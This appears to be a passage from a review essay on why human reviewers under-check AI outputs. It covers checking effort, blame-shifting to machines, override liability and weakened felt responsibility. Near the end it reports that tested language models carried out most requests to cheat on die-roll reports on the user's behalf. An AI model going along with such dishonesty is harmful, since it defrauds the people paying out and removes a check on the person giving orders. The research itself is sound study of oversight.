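In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmers did something beyond the compulsory check, such as running the code or asking the agent about it. But in 23 cases this was generic, like rerunning the example from the instructions or telling the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not have exposed this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. In 35 cases the programmers produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, but in five of those they failed to see what it meant.

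Thinking of the refund test takes more effort than rerunning an example, so a generic check can save programmers effort while still letting them feel careful. It can also be the best check they know how to do, and more proficient programmers did find more defects. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

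After the first three tasks, the researchers showed all the programmers how they had done. The share of silent defects fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, even though the programmers were no more likely to do extra checks (about 92% in the first round and 91% in the second). *Looks Fine to Me* attributes the gain to better-targeted checks and better interpretation of what those checks found. One participant said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions".

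A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Only 12 people contributed to the first figure and 6 to the second, and some defects were much harder to find than others. The difference remained after an adjustment for difficulty, but the researchers rightly call it suggestive. If the result holds up, one correct output is enough to undo most of the caution that a failure produces.

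### When a correction takes extra work

A reviewer who suspects an error can also save effort by letting it pass instead of fixing it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 people who reviewed figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each beside a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted but the researchers had actually chosen. Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

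People who had to type a correction made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. They were still slightly more accurate overall, at 68% against 66%, because they also rejected fewer correct figures, but this difference in accuracy disappeared in a regression that controlled for other factors. The extra work seems to have made people need more doubt before they objected, without making them better at telling right figures from wrong ones. That is harmless if a false alarm is as bad as a missed error. In oversight a missed error is usually worse, so requiring even a little extra work to object leads reviewers to make more of the worse kind of mistake. The effect was small, and Beck and colleagues describe it as a weak tendency.

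Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus by finishing among the most accurate 10%, but they did no better than the rest. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or many people may already have been trying and lacked the necessary knowledge. Participants caught 82% of the altered digits and similar slips that the researchers had introduced, but only 31% of the errors that could be spotted only with an understanding of the reporting rules.

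### Is it wrong to check a reliable system rarely?

Attention is limited, and checking every output of a system that almost never fails wastes most of it. A low rate of checking therefore does not prove complacency. People are complacent only if they check less often than the error rate, the stakes and the effort of checking would justify. Shaw and Nave concede that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best policy when the system is better than the person. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Shaw said that turning off thought can be good, but named education and health care as settings where it should not happen.

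The experiments on chatbots, coding agents and emissions figures are weak evidence against this defence, because errors in them were so common. The chatbot in the puzzle experiments was wrong about half the time, the film model nearly always, and the coding agent on four tasks out of six. Someone whose habits suit a system that errs 2% of the time will look careless when an experimenter raises the rate to 50%. Skitka's students are harder to defend, because they knew the aid was imperfect, overestimated how often it failed, and needed only a glance to check it.

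Whether it is sensible to check rarely depends partly on how the person came to think the system was reliable. One of the AI users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* described looking closely at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." It is hard to know when there is enough evidence to stop. The skilled reviewer from earlier finds 60% of errors, loses 1,000 for each one missed and spends 20 on each check, so checking is worthwhile if more than 3.3% of outputs are wrong. At exactly that rate, each check has a 2% chance of finding an error, so the reviewer needs about 150 checks in a row without finding one to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower. Twenty clean checks are weak evidence, and the single clean output that may have reassured the programmers is much weaker, since even a system that errs 10% of the time would pass twenty checks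 in a row 29% of the time.

These calculations assume that the check can find the errors that matter. A programmer who reruns the supplied example a hundred times learns only that the example works. Generic checks like this can do harm because they build confidence in the system without testing it.

A sensible reviewer also keeps checking a few outputs at random after the system has earned some trust, because its error rate can change. Suppose the reviewer checks one output in ten, recognizes every error in those checked, and the error rate jumps to 10%. On average, the reviewer will find the first error after about 100 outputs, by which time the system will have made about 10 errors. That many errors is tolerable for tags on holiday photographs, where someone can fix them later, but not for drug orders.

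Finally, the threshold depends on how much of the loss the reviewer expects to bear. A skilled reviewer who expects to bear only half of it does better to stop checking once the error rate falls below 6.7%, rather than 3.3%. When the rate is between the two, other people bear part of the loss from the errors that get through.

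## Escaping blame for a wrong decision

The share of the loss from an error that a reviewer expects to bear depends partly on whom other people will blame. If accepting a machine's output shifts some of that blame elsewhere, r in the inequality falls, and so does the reviewer's incentive to check. Economists have measured shifts in blame by letting people harmed by a decision take money from those who made it.

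### A game with punishment

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide 20 points, each worth 3 Swiss francs. Player A could choose a fair split, which gave everyone 5 points, or an unfair one, which gave A and a second player, B, 9 points each and the two C players 1 point each. A could also hand the choice to B, who then had to choose. One randomly selected C could then give up a point to take up to seven points from the others. Before learning what had happened, the C players stated how they would punish each possible course of events.

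In another version, A could delegate only to a computerized die, which had a 40% chance of producing the unfair split. The table gives the average number of points that C players took after an unfair split.

| How the unfair split came about | Taken from A | Taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A delegated, and B chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A chose it (die version) | 4.64 | 0.35 |
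| A delegated, and the die produced it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to B cut A's punishment by 69%. It also earned A the most, an average of 5.93 points after punishment, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. The share of A players who delegated was 17% when C players could not punish and 56% when they could. In a version with ten rounds, delegation rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second, and C players did not punish delegators more as they gained experience.

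Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that people hold each player responsible according to how much that player's move raised the chance of the unfair split. Based on the choices players made, that chance was about 39% at the start. Delegating to B raised it to 40%, and B's unfair choice raised it to 100%. By this measure, A was responsible for about 1 of the 61 percentage points, or 2%. The measure predicted punishment better than theories based on unequal outcomes or bad intentions, but the C players still directed about a quarter of their punishment at A, who could have guaranteed a fair split.

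The die is the closest thing in the game to a machine, since it has no intentions and nobody can punish it. Delegating to it still cut A's punishment by 36%. When A delegated to B, A and B together lost about as many points as when A chose the unfair split alone, so the blame had shifted from A to B. Their combined loss fell from 4.99 to 3.66 when A delegated to the die, so some of the blame disappeared.

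### Who can take the responsibility

Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham studied when people delegate decisions. In one experiment, described in Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’*, participants imagined booking a hotel for themselves or for their boss, and could leave the choice to an office manager. They delegated more often when the room was for the boss, especially when all the options were unappealing two-star hotels. Across the experiments, people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice for someone else as one for themselves.

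Participants delegated less if the boss would never know who had made the booking, which suggests that they wanted to avoid blame. Even then, they delegated more than when booking for themselves, so some probably also wanted to avoid feeling responsible, a separate motive discussed in the next section.

In *With great power, comes great responsibility* (Steffel, 2016), participants facing unappealing options would pass the choice even to a co-worker who knew nothing about the matter. But they delegated less when they would remain officially responsible for the result, and they avoided delegating to people of lower status, because they expected to be blamed anyway. They did not turn to a coin flip in the same way, presumably because a coin could not relieve them of responsibility.

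On this evidence, it should be hard to shift blame onto a machine. It has no rank, and the person who approves its output usually remains officially responsible, as the lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell did. But the participants were imagining these situations, and the C players in Zurich, who could take away real money, were more lenient toward people who had used a die.

### Blame after a machine's mistake

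Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested whether people can shift blame to a machine. Each of 149 participants solved ten visual puzzles, then decided whether their own answers or an agent's would count. For some the agent was another participant, and for others it was an algorithm programmed to make as many errors as the participants did. The researchers drew one of the ten answers at random, and a third person earned money if it was right. That person could raise or cut the decider's pay by up to 40 units (€4), and set a separate amount for each combination of the decider's choice and the result.

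| Average reward after a wrong answer | Decider used own answers | Decider delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Agent was a person | 7.29 | 8.26 |
| Agent was an algorithm | 8.53 | 12.96 |

Deciders earned significantly more when they delegated to the algorithm than when they used their own answers, but not when they delegated to a person. All four averages are positive, so the deciders gained a bigger reward rather than a smaller fine. They also lost no credit for delegating to the algorithm when the answer was right.

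This is weak evidence that delegating to a machine shields people from blame better than delegating to another person. The effect for the algorithm was barely significant (p = 0.041), and Feier and colleagues did not test whether it was larger than the effect for a human agent. A rough calculation from their figures gives p ≈ 0.2 for that comparison, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

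The deciders did not take much advantage of the leniency either. About 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a person, which is not a significant difference. People were more likely to delegate if they thought they had made more errors, which is a good reason to delegate.

In an earlier experiment, Gogoll and Uhl found that people hesitated to give a machine a task that affected someone else, and that observers were fairly critical of those who did. In Ismagilova and Ploner's *Ain't blaming you* (2025), one participant invested another's money, either personally or through an algorithm. The owner of the money then rewarded or penalized the investor, either before or after learning the result. Owners who knew the result based their rewards and penalties heavily on it, whether the investor or the algorithm had made the choice. Investors whose owners would know about a loss had the most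 to gain from shifting blame, but they used the algorithm no more than the others.

Delegating to a machine can even reduce goodwill. In the lending experiment in *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026), borrowers were less likely to repay when the lender had delegated the decision to lend, and the drop was larger for delegation to an algorithm than to a person. Borrowers explained that the lender had shown little effort or involvement. Lenders were still more willing to delegate to the algorithm, so they may not have expected this reaction.

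The threat of punishment tripled delegation in Zurich but seems to have had little effect on the use of algorithms in these experiments. The most likely reason is that the A players could gain from an unfair split only at the expense of the people who would judge them, whereas a wrong puzzle answer was an honest mistake that didn't benefit the decider. Irlenbusch describes experiments by Hüholt and Szech in which participants making moral choices, with real donations at stake, delegated more often to AI than to another person. People may therefore want to shift blame to a machine mainly for decisions that others would resent. Reviewers mostly risk honest mistakes, so they may be less eager to escape punishment than the A players were, unless their employer punishes such mistakes harshly.

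Some people also seem more inclined than others to avoid blame by delegating. *Delegation Decisions in Finance* (2023) reports an experiment in which people chose who would invest for them. Those with a stronger tendency to blame others were more likely to delegate, as were those with more trust in the available algorithm or professional. The experiment did not manipulate either trait, so these findings are correlational.

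### A machine as a team-mate

People may hold someone more responsible for an error when that person's teammate is an AI rather than another human. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,801 people across four studies to read about a two-member team at a bank that had made an error with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The team paired an employee with either another employee or an AI system, and nothing in the story indicated which member had caused the error. Participants then divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 (all the teammate's) to 100 (all the employee's).

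Participants assigned the employee between 7 and 14 more points when the team-mate was an AI. This held for serious and minor errors, and whether participants read about the employee or imagined being the employee. They also saw the AI as less free to choose its actions. In the study that measured this perception, it statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies, but the effect appeared in all four.

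The two papers make different comparisons, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Feier and colleagues compared people who delegated a task with people who did it themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI team-mate with a human one and had no condition in which the employee worked alone. Their participants had to divide 100 points of responsibility and gave the AI roughly 35 to 50, which an employee working alone might have had to bear. A machine may therefore take some of the blame, but less than a colleague would. Feier and colleagues also cite work by Shank and colleagues in which people put less blame on humans who monitored an AI than on humans who worked alone.

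In the fourth study, outside observers judged the employee more harshly than participants who imagined being the employee judged themselves. For AI-human teams, observers assigned the employee 64 points, while those imagining the role assigned themselves 56. The gap is not specific to AI, since the figures for all-human teams were 55 and 45. The story did not reveal who had caused the error, so we can't tell which group was right. But a reviewer who expects others to judge them as they judge themselves may underestimate how much they will be blamed.

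If so, some reviewers hope for protection they will not get. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls people in this position "moral crumple zones", because they absorb the blame for accidents they had little power to prevent. These reviewers may still check too little, because they decide whether to check based on the blame they expect rather than the blame they eventually receive.

### The cost of an override

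Blame can also affect what reviewers do after they have checked. Someone who accepts a wrong output can at least point to the machine, while someone who overrides a correct one acted against advice. Let q be the reviewer's probability that the AI is wrong, Bf the blame for accepting a wrong output, and Bo the blame for overriding a correct one. Assume that nobody blames a reviewer for a correct decision and that overriding a wrong output puts it right. Then

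expected blame from accepting = q · Bf

expected blame from overriding = (1 − q) · Bo

Overriding is safer for the reviewer only if (1 − q) · Bo < q · Bf, which rearranges to

q > Bo / (Bo + Bf)

If wrongly accepting the AI's output and wrongly overriding it bring equal blame, a reviewer who wants to minimize blame overrides whenever the probability that the AI is wrong exceeds 0.5. If a wrong override brings three times as much blame, that threshold rises to 3/4 = 0.75. With 1 unit of blame for a wrong acceptance (Bf = 1) and 3 for a wrong override (Bo = 3), a reviewer who is 60% sure that the AI is wrong faces an expected blame of 0.6 for accepting and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for overriding. The reviewer will therefore accept an output that is probably wrong, even without having lost any skill or trusting the machine too much.

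A high threshold also makes checking less worthwhile. Suppose 5% of outputs are wrong, and a check raises doubts about 60% of the wrong ones and 2% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, the check would raise doubts about 30 wrong ones and 19 correct ones, so a doubtful output has a 61% chance of being wrong. A reviewer with a threshold of 0.5 would override it, but one with a threshold of 0.75 would accept it anyway, so for the second reviewer the check takes effort and cannot change the decision. Checking may even be risky for that reviewer if a record remains of the doubts they ignored.

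Under the same rule, fear of blame can also lead people to reject a machine's advice. Irlenbusch cites a study by Allen and Choudhury in which experienced workers resisted an algorithm's advice because they felt more accountable for the consequences of accepting bad advice. If accepting a wrong output brings three times as much blame as overriding a correct one, the threshold falls to 0.25, and the reviewer will reject many outputs that are probably correct.

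### Mock jurors and doctors

Mock-juror studies provide estimates of Bo and Bf. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes an experiment in which 652 people read about a radiologist whose patient sued over a missed brain bleed, and 682 read about a similar lawsuit over a missed cancer. The researchers varied what an AI had found and whether participants learned its error rate. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

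| What the AI did | Missed bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| Missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| Flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| Flagged it, and half of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors judged radiologists who had dismissed a correct AI flag more harshly than those who had worked without AI. When the AI had also missed the problem, jurors judged radiologists about as harshly as those without AI, so the AI's agreement offered little protection unless jurors knew that it was rarely wrong.

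If these percentages measure blame, missing a bleed after disagreeing with the AI was about 1.5 times as blameworthy as missing it along with the AI. For a missed cancer, the ratio was about 1.2. If both errors do equal harm, these ratios would put the override threshold at 0.59 for bleeds and 0.55 for cancers, well below 0.75. Disclosing the AI's error rates leaves the thresholds almost unchanged, at 0.59 and 0.56, because it reduced the blame for a miss whether the radiologist had agreed or disagreed with the AI. Disclosure may make radiologists safer from lawsuits without making them much more willing to disagree with the AI.

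The two errors are rarely equal in radiology. A radiologist who dismisses a flag risks missing a bleed, while one who accepts a false flag orders an unnecessary scan. Suppose jurors would side with the patient in 10% of lawsuits over unnecessary scans. A radiologist who only wanted to minimize blame would order a scan whenever the chance of a bleed exceeded 15% without AI, or 12% after an AI flag. Most of this caution comes from the difference between the two errors, which also reflects real harm to patients. The flag adds a little. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, thinks the extra pressure matters. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird argues that radiologists have reason to go along with an AI's reading because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high", and that patients have more follow-up tests and anxiety as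 a result.

That article describes a further experiment with 282 people, again about a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI flag. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the flag, about 75% of participants judged that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. When the radiologist had also read the scan beforehand without AI, 53% did. The mistake was the same in both cases, but the first reading may have looked like evidence of independent judgment. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* notes that the benefit may come from giving an interpretation before seeing the AI's answer rather than from reading the scan twice.

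Physicians seem to risk more blame for rejecting an AI's conventional advice than for rejecting its unusual advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which an AI recommended standard or nonstandard care, a physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants judged physicians more leniently for accepting standard advice than for rejecting it, but whether physicians accepted or rejected nonstandard advice made no clear difference. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, found the same pattern and extended it to German physicians, whose judgments matter because some legal systems rely on court-appointed experts instead of lay jurors.

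A physician who rejects standard advice departs from both the AI and normal practice, so the study cannot show how much of the extra blame comes from disobeying the AI. The result for nonstandard advice is more informative because the physician departs from either the AI or normal practice, but not both. If accepting and rejecting that advice attract similar blame, the AI's support seems to offset much of the usual penalty for unconventional treatment.

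All these studies used short written cases, whereas real jurors would hear experts and argue with one another. The law is also unsettled. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that a clinician may face liability for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. It cites a September 2026 article reporting that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Until courts decide such cases, clinicians have to guess at both Bo and Bf.

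### Bail decisions in Kentucky

Judges deciding on bail face more blame for wrongly releasing someone than for wrongly detaining someone. A violent crime by a released defendant can make the news, but nobody can see that a detained defendant would have stayed out of trouble. Suppose a judge expects nine times as much blame for a wrong release as for a wrong detention. To minimize expected blame, the judge would release only defendants with less than a 10% chance of reoffending. If a recommendation to release halves the blame for a wrong release, that cut-off rises to about 18%, even though the judge has learned nothing new about the defendant.

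Some evidence of this outside the laboratory comes from Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail. The recommendations that came with it favoured release without money bail for defendants below the highest risk level. The economist Alex Albright compared cases with and without a recommendation, and found that lenient recommendations made judges more lenient in borderline cases. Albright suggests that the recommendations reduced the damage to judges' reputations when a lenient decision turned out badly.

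Judges may instead have read the recommendation as information about the defendant or as an instruction from the legislature, or followed it to save effort. Megan Stevenson, who also studied the Kentucky law, found that it changed how judges set bail but increased releases only slightly, and that the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. If judges at first followed the recommendation mainly to avoid blame, they may have come to doubt that it would protect them.

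Protection from blame can also improve decisions. If a judge detains low-risk defendants for fear of bad press, a machine's recommendation that reduces this fear may bring the judge's decisions closer to what the judge believes is right. The same recommendation could do harm if it led the judge to stop looking at the details of the case.

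## Feeling less responsible for the outcome

Even reviewers who are sure to escape blame for an error have some reason to check, because they can feel guilty about missing it. That reason is weaker if the outcome doesn't feel like their own doing.

Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argued that computers can act as a "moral buffer", which lets people distance themselves from the harm their actions cause. The main example was weapons. During the Iraq war, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, and their operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. Cummings suggested that people may treat a computer as another member of the group and pass some responsibility to it, as group members do with one another.

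Cummings did not measure the moral buffer, but supported the idea partly with Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience. When told to give someone electric shocks, 70% of people refused if they could see the victim, but only 35% refused if the victim was somewhere else. Those experiments concern distance from the victim, and no machine took part in the decision. A benefits officer who only reads files is distant from the applicants with or without AI. AI adds something other than the officer that appears to have made the decision.

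Psychologists have proposed that when someone else could also have acted, people feel less agency and pay less attention to the results of their actions. If the same happens when people share a task with an AI, they may miss more errors.

### Sharing a task with another person

In an experiment reported in *Beyond self-serving bias* (Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues, 2017), people took actions with more or less bad results, sometimes alone and sometimes with another player who could have acted instead. They reported less agency when the other player was present, even though it was always obvious who had caused each result. They also showed a weaker feedback-related negativity, a dip in the brain's electrical activity about a quarter of a second after someone sees a result. Researchers use this dip as a sign of how closely a person is monitoring outcomes.

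*Losing Control in Social Situations* (Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues, 2018) followed this up with a similar task in a brain scanner. Twenty people had to stop an inflating balloon before it burst. They lost between 1 and 30 points for stopping it, with smaller losses the longer they waited, and at least 80 if it burst. In some rounds another player could stop the balloon instead, and then the participant lost nothing. A red box on the screen showed who had acted. The researchers analysed only the rounds in which the participant stopped the balloon, so people had pressed the same button for the same range of losses whether or not another player was present.

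Participants still felt less control when the other player was there. The drop was no larger after big losses than after small ones, which *Losing Control in Social Situations* takes as evidence that people were not strategically blaming the other player for bad results. The lower ratings may be reasonable, though, because the result depended partly on the other player's choice not to step in.

Beyer and colleagues think people feel less control because having to guess what the other player will do makes it harder to decide when to act. Brain areas linked to thinking about other minds were more active in the shared rounds, and higher activity in one of them, the precuneus, was associated with lower ratings of control. On this account, a harder decision reduces both people's sense of agency and how closely they monitor outcomes. Neither effect has to cause the other, so making people feel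 more responsible might not make them monitor more closely.

*Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain* (El Zein, Dolan and Bahrami, 2022) studied shared choices instead of shared actions. Forty people repeatedly chose between two gambles while the researchers recorded their brains' magnetic fields. In some rounds, a participant decided alone. In others, the participant and one other player both chose but only one of their choices counted, or a group of five decided by majority vote. In the remaining rounds, another player chose and the participant only pressed a button.

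Feelings of responsibility dropped by 0.76 standard deviations from deciding alone to deciding in a pair, by another 0.24 in a group of five, and by another 0.96 when someone else decided. The brain's response to the result, 200 to 300 milliseconds after it appeared, weakened in the same order.

In El Zein and colleagues' study, half of all gambles won in every condition, but participants' control over the outcome varied. Their choice always counted when they were alone, only sometimes in a pair or group, and never when another player decided. People who felt less responsible in a group were therefore largely right. But in the balloon task, people felt less control over something they had clearly done themselves, which is closer to the position of a reviewer who clicks "approve" on an AI's draft.

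The gambling study also gives little support to the idea that people share decisions to disown failures. When the group had chosen what they wanted, participants claimed extra credit for wins and did not disown results that brought no win, though they did disown such results when they had decided alone. El Zein and colleagues had expected participants to shift responsibility for bad results onto the group.

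In both lines of research, participants believed that their partners were people. The researchers also didn't test whether anyone missed an error, since the result appeared on the screen and participants had nothing to find or correct. Someone with a weaker brain response to a result may have seen it clearly but cared less about it, learned less from it or been less surprised by it.

These brain responses also came after the decision, whereas a reviewer scrutinizes something before approving it. El Zein and colleagues looked for an earlier effect and found that the brain's preparation to press a button was weaker in shared decisions. However, their first test of this was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the effect appeared only when they pooled pairs and groups. People took about as long to choose in a pair (601 milliseconds) or a group (615) as they did alone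 (606), so there was no obvious sign that they thought less.

### When the partner is a machine

When Francesca Ciardo and colleagues gave people a robot partner in the balloon task, the participants again reported less control than when they acted alone. This did not happen when the partner was a mechanical pump. People may therefore share responsibility with a machine only if it seems to have intentions of its own.

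The machine doesn't need a body to have this effect, though. *Working with an Online Artificial Partner* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) describes two online experiments in which people had to stop a growing circle, either alone or with "Bobby", a simple program shown as a smiling face on the screen, which could also stop it. Participants rated how much control they felt from 1 to 100. They also reproduced the time between a tone that sounded when the circle stopped and the circle's change of colour. People tend to perceive an action and its effect as closer together in time when they caused the effect, so psychologists use a shortened interval as an indirect measure of agency.

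| | Alone | Bobby watching | Bobby able to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control rating, first experiment | 68.7 | – | 63.5 |
| Control rating, second experiment | 71.6 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
| Reproduced interval as share of true interval, first experiment | 0.98 | – | 0.91 |
| Reproduced interval as share of true interval, second experiment | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

The two measures gave conflicting results. People said they had less control when Bobby could act, but they perceived less time between their action and its effect, which implies a stronger sense of agency. Being watched by Bobby made no significant difference to either measure. Le and colleagues suggest that the ratings reflect how people consciously assign responsibility, while the intervals reflect how strongly the mind links an action to its effect. If so, an artificial partner changed what people thought about their responsibility without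 weakening the link that is supposed to keep them paying attention to results.

The interval result is less secure than the ratings. The statistical evidence for it was weak in the first experiment, and researchers still dispute whether shortened intervals measure agency or just the perception of cause and effect. But the result is a reason not to assume that low ratings of control mean a general loss of agency.

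*ERP markers of action planning and outcome monitoring in human-robot interaction* (Hinz, Ciardo and Wykowska, 2021) directly tested whether people monitor results less when they work with a machine. Twenty-seven people played the balloon game alone and with Cozmo, a small toy robot, while the researchers recorded their brain activity. On average, the feedback-related negativity was about the same in both conditions, but larger losses produced a larger negativity when people played alone and a smaller one when they played with Cozmo.

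The experiment's other measures were mixed. One early sign of visual attention to the result was weaker with the robot, and another was stronger. When the researchers calculated the feedback-related negativity differently, it was larger with the robot. Because the experiment had so few people and so many measures, it is only weak evidence that a machine partner dulls the response to large losses.

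Participants left some of the work to Cozmo. They stopped the balloon in 87% of rounds when alone and 52% when the robot could also act. Yet the balloon burst less often with the robot (9.3% of rounds) than without it (12.6%). Doing less was sensible because the robot was useful, much as with Skitka's imperfect alarm. The experiment didn't include a robot that failed without warning.

People may even monitor a machine more closely than a person. In *Coordinating With a Robot Partner Affects Neural Processing Related to Action Monitoring*, participants and a partner kept a virtual ball on a circular track by tilting a tablet together. When the researchers disturbed the ball, participants' brains responded more strongly if the partner was a robot than if it was a human. The robot may have been slow and prone to error, which would give people good reason to watch the ball. When an AI writes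 fluent drafts, a reviewer doesn't see similar signs that it might make mistakes.

### Drone oversight with fewer options

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) studied responsibility in a task that looks much more like oversight. In the study, 274 people monitored an autonomous delivery drone through ten 40-second videos. In each flight, a sound signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

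A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants had six, four, two or one action left to choose from. In each of the first nine flights, at least one of the remaining actions would save the drone. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

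People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than each of the other groups. They also felt they had done less to cause it and had understood less about it. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between people with two, four and six actions, so having any choice at all seems to have mattered much more than the number of options.

The people given one action also made more successful decisions, and faster. That was almost inevitable, since in the first nine flights they could fail only by rejecting the correct action or running out of time. Having two actions instead of six did not detectably improve decisions. The AI always removed the least suitable actions first, which people might have avoided anyway.

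It is less clear whether people who felt less responsible held the AI more responsible. According to the abstract, judgments about the AI and its developer did not change between the groups. But the results show a statistically significant difference for the AI between people with one action and people with six, without making clear which group held it more responsible. That difference was small. A rough calculation from the test statistics suggests that the number of actions explained about 36% of the variation in how people ranked their own responsibility, but only 3% for the AI's. In their own ratings, then, people did not shift most of the responsibility they stopped feeling onto the AI.

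How responsible people felt also didn't match what they could have done. Nobody could have saved the drone on the last flight, yet people who had a choice felt more responsible for losing it. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering "pseudo-choices" that give the overseer no real power to prevent harm. An extra button might make overseers feel more responsible and make them easier to blame, without making anyone safer.

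### Does feeling less responsible let errors through?

The drone study cannot settle this question, because the interface fixed how accurate participants who had only one action could be. It also measured how responsible participants felt only after the last crash, when that feeling could no longer affect their decisions. The participants were novices with nothing real at stake, although their written reasons for each decision suggest they stayed engaged throughout.

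With artificial partners, there is good evidence that people report less control when the partner can act, and that overseers feel less responsible when a machine leaves them no choice. The evidence that people monitor results less is weak and inconsistent. None of these experiments measured whether people miss more errors as a result, so that conclusion is an inference. The machines were a toy robot, a smiling face and a simulated filter, all much simpler than current AI models.

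The inference is still plausible, because people may learn from results how carefully they need to check. A reviewer who notices that an approved output turned out badly is likely to check the next one more carefully, as the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* seemed to do after a visible failure. If sharing work with an AI makes people notice fewer of these failures, they will go on checking too little. But many reviewers never find out how the outputs they approved turned out, so this explanation adds little in their case.

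Weak scrutiny could also cause people to feel less responsible. A reviewer who skims a draft has contributed little to it and may feel less responsible for it as a result. A survey that found weak scrutiny among people who feel less responsible would not show which came first.

### Cheating through a machine

Feeling less responsible may also make people more willing to do things they would otherwise be ashamed of. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with die rolls in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten rolls in private and earned 1 cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they had seen. Some reported the numbers themselves, while others instructed a machine to report for them. The first experiment had 597 participants and the second had 801, and their results were nearly identical.

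| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for what the machine should report for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain this by the moral discomfort of cheating. Writing "if the die shows 2, report 6" means spelling out a lie, but someone who turns a dial toward profit can leave the machine to work out the lie and keep a better opinion of themselves.

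Part of the difference may come from the instructions. Probably only one of the dial's seven settings produced fully honest reports, so people who set it carelessly would usually count as cheats. But the main results held when the researchers measured how far the reported numbers exceeded the true ones. The drop in honesty from 95% to 75% among people who wrote rules is harder to explain by reduced moral discomfort, because they had to spell out every lie, and Köbis and colleagues had not expected the drop. Writing one dishonest rule may be easier than lying ten times in a row.

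In *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025) kept the dial but varied its labels and whether people could preview its effects. Among 788 participants, those who could preview exactly what the algorithm would report at each setting cheated as much as those who could not. Changing the labels to "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" reduced the share of people who chose the most dishonest setting from 31% to 20%, and raised the share who chose the fully honest one from 11% to 30%. People therefore cheated through the machine even when they knew what it would do, and they did so more when nothing on the screen called it cheating.

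These experiments do not show that people delegate to feel less responsible. In the second experiment by Köbis and colleagues, participants could choose whether to use the machine. The researchers predicted that more people would use it when they could give vague instructions, but about half used it regardless of the kind of instruction they had to give. In a third experiment, where participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, there was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than they asked people to.

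Human delegates often refused to cheat when told to, even though refusing lost them money, while the four language models tested, among them GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out 79% to 98% of requests for full cheating. These are old models, and explicit prohibitions made them comply less. But a human delegate can act as a check on the person giving the orders, and an organisation loses that check if it replaces the delegate with a machine that complies.

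*Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman, 2025) provides better evidence that people seek out a machine to relieve them of responsibility. Participants divided $10 between themselves and a stranger. They could let ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code, but this made the experiment take much longer. About 35% did so anyway, so they cannot have done it to save effort.

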